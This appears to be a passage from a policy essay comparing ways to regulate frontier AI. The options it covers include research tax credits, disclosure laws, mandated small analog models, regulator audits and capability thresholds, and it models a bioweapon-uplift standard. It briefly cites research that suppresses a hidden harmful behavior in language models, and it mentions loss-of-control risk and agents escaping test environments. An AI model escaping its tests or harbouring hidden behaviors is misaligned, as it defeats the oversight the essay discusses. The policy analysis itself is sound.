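In April 2026, when Congress had little interest in mandates, Arbel proposed starting with rewards. One model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed how they spent it. Arbel thinks AI developers need a similar push. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team got only 1 to 2%. Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using safety-certified AI systems, which would give foreign developers a reason to seek certification too.

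A research credit can be expensive for what it achieves, because it also pays for work that companies would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on safety research, and a 20% credit leads it to raise that to $550 million. The government then pays $110 million for $50 million of extra research. A credit on only the increase would cost $10 million, though developers could still relabel other work as safety research.

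Arbel's plan sets no date for mandates. It relies partly on the courts, which could treat the best developers' practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. The political argument for starting with rewards has also weakened since April. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump could still veto a law.

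Disclosure laws are a stricter starting point. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's law as a way to gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. It is still unclear whether developers' reports will contain useful information or turn into boilerplate.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) explains why Anthropic supported disclosure first. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it was unclear how best to test for this, so a detailed law could have missed the main risks. Amodei called for binding rules after Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. Amodei's main evidence was that model's abilities, not a report under a disclosure law. By then, Amodei feared, the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology.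 Legislators who wait for clear evidence of a danger may not get it until the danger has arrived.

### Small models for outside researchers

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose a mandate to speed up research. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to release a small "analog" model trained on the same data, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Outside researchers could use the small model to look for safety methods that also work on the large one. Developers would have up to three months after each frontier release to check the small model for dangerous abilities.

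The cost would be low, about $93,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters. The benefit depends on whether methods transfer between models of very different sizes. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers learned to suppress a hidden harmful behavior in a model with half a billion parameters by adjusting its internal signals. They transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the behavior from nearly 100% of triggered cases to under 5%. But those models were only three to six times as large as the first, while under the proposal a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog.

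This mandate would require no invention. It would give outside researchers better material, which could help whether the government regulates early or late. The main danger is that nobody can recall a small model after release if it turns out to have inherited a harmful ability.

### Minimum standards and audits

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that a regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety practices and review them on a fixed cycle. The regulator could change the technical details but never lower the level of protection. ARI writes, "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could demand more than any developer had shown to be possible. But the regulator could also tighten the standard because a developer had demonstrated a better safeguard, which brings back the risk of regulatory hold-up.

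Government staff would conduct all the examinations at first. Private firms would join later, and only for risks where the regulator found enough qualified firms. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or release would stop until they settled the dispute, which would give the developer a reason to produce convincing evidence quickly. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so developers might put off expensive changes as that date approached.

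Amodei's June proposal focuses on having outside testers check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, as it can with an unsafe airplane.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker framework. Under it, the government's AI testing center would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Congress could weaken the rule by cutting the center's budget. If every model instead had to wait until the center finished, a staff shortage could delay harmless models.

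### Amodei's November plan and the shrinking lead time

As Parekh summarizes it, Amodei's November plan would extend control from releasing models to training them, and the government or licensed testers could block either. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, like bank supervisors, with much the same access as employees. Above certain capability thresholds, a developer could not train or release a model unless safety and security had improved to match its capabilities. This requirement is the most technology-forcing part of the plan, but its strength depends on who sets the thresholds and how they measure whether safety and security have improved enough.

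Developers would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company produced a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by at most 50 to 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the older model. Anthropic lets its safety researchers use the new model during the wait, which gives them a short head start.

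*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. At that speed, a two-year lead time covers what used to be four years of progress. Engineers working on car exhaust had a stable target, because a 1975 car posed much the same problem as a 1970 car, but an AI safeguard may have to work on models several generations newer than the ones its inventors tested.

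A duty tied to a capability, as in Amodei's thresholds, deals with this better than a duty tied only to a date. ARI's regulator would also receive quarterly reports on how far developers had automated their own research, and another report within four business days of any major change. Without these reports, AI could improve faster than the regulator revised its standards.

When AI progresses quickly, a company that delays alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security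 work. No law required either step. A mandate might therefore change Anthropic's research less than its competitors' research, though Anthropic alone decides when its classifiers are good enough.

### Breakthroughs or regulatory capture?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the common claim that safety rules would make American developers lose to China, arguing that performance standards drive breakthroughs. Abiri cites California's electric-car quota and a review of 58 studies of environmental regulation, but this evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. The quota worked more like a technology standard than a performance standard, and it probably did little for the lithium-ion batteries that Tesla relied on. The review concerns the competitiveness of companies and countries rather than invention.

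Abiri has better evidence that predictable procedures save time. In 1992 Congress let the US drug regulator charge companies fees to pay for reviews. The median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after that law and later reforms. A well-funded AI testing center could perhaps be strict without being slow. Abiri concedes that bad rules slow companies down, citing American banking rules that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

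Other critics distrust the companies that are asking for regulation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). In September Sacks had already portrayed the alarm over AI as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) favors regulation but opposes letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

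A company with a stake in a rule can be right that the rule is necessary and still distort its details, as DuPont did with the Montreal Protocol. The usual form of regulatory capture, in which large companies burden small ones with paperwork, is unlikely here because Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, and ARI's covers only those that spend at least $100 million a year on training. A bigger danger is that the leading developers will influence the tests. ARI's plan would reduce this danger by paying private examiners through a government fund, limiting how much of their income could come from one developer, and letting the government choose some of them.

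### One rule under three designs

Suppose Congress passes a law in January 2027 to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Independent testers will try to get such help from each new frontier model, and the law requires that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeed. With the best affordable safeguards, one in 100 succeeds.

Testers could check this. If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed on average, the chance that a model withstands 3,000 independent attempts is:

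0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

Withstanding all 3,000 attacks would therefore be good evidence that a model meets the standard. The testers would have to vary their attacks, since a trick that works once may work every time.

Congress could write the rule in three ways.

| Design | What the law says |
|---|---|
| Research first | The government funds research. Developers must meet the standard 12 months after the regulator finds an affordable method. |
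| Mandate first | From January 1, 2028, developers may not release a new frontier model that fails the standard. |
| Dated standard with support | The same ban starts on the same date, but the government funds research from the start. The regulator may suspend the standard once, for six months, if independent testers find that no available method meets it. During that time, new models must match the best result anyone has achieved and must not be more useful for making weapons than models already on sale. |

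The next table assumes that the regulator needs six months to confirm that a method works and is affordable. Existing models stay on sale in every case.

| When the method arrives | Research first | Mandate first | Dated standard with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Standard applies from January 2029 | Standard applies from January 2028 | Standard applies from January 2028 |
| July 2028 | Standard applies from January 2030 | No new releases for six months, unless Congress gives in | Only limited releases for six months, then the full standard |
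| Never | No standard | No new releases until Congress changes the law | Only limited releases for six months, then none until Congress changes the law |

If the method arrives early, the research-first law takes effect a year later than the others. If developers release a new model every four months, three generations would come out that year without the required protection. Developers could also delay the standard by hiding their progress, as California's carmakers could in the early 1960s. The law would also affect when the method arrives, since a deadline and public funding can both speed up research.

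If the method is late, Congress will be under pressure to relax the mandate-first law, and developers who expect it to give in will invest less. The threat to block new models is still more believable than the EPA's power to shut down carmakers, since AI companies could keep selling their existing models. The suspension clause in the supported design offers some relief without letting more dangerous models through. It also protects a developer that succeeds early, because its competitors cannot get a suspension once a method is available. That developer might refuse to share its method, so the law could require it to license the method at a modest royalty, as Arbel suggests for safety inventions.

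If no method is ever developed, a research-first approach leaves the public unprotected while models become more capable. A plain mandate protects people only as long as Congress refuses to weaken it. The supported design also ends in a vote, but Congress would have independent evidence about what had failed, and could fall back on the interim limit, which is stricter than no standard. The supported design would need more money and more skilled testers than the other two, and a mistaken finding that no method existed could excuse developers who had not tried hard enough.

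### When a failure cannot be undone

In earlier cases, regulators learned a lot from failure. Deaths from airbags, for instance, led NHTSA to change its crash test. Learning from failure would be far more dangerous with a model that could help someone start an epidemic. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded, and withdrawing the model would not reverse an epidemic that had already started.

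Rare disasters also teach regulators little until one happens. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% a year if safeguards are poor and 0.2% if they are good, and a regulator thinks each equally likely. After three years without a disaster, the probability that the safeguards are good is:

0.998³ ÷ (0.998³ + 0.98³) ≈ 51%

Three quiet years have raised the regulator's confidence by only about one percentage point. Regulators would learn much more from failed tests and near misses, such as agents that escape from test environments. ARI would require developers to report incidents promptly and would let senior officials stop a dangerous activity at once. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which may be hard to produce for a kind of disaster that has never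 happened.

Regulators have reason to treat a mistaken release of an AI model as worse than a mistaken delay, because a company can release a postponed model later but cannot reverse the harm from one it released too soon. In 1973 Judge Leventhal told the EPA to treat wrongly enforcing car emission standards as worse than wrongly delaying them, partly because a year's delay would do little harm to air quality.

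Delay would also make people wait longer for benefits such as new medicines. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a long delay by the United States alone could erase that lead. These drawbacks are a reason to restrict the models that would add to the danger and let developers keep releasing the rest, as the suspension clause above does.
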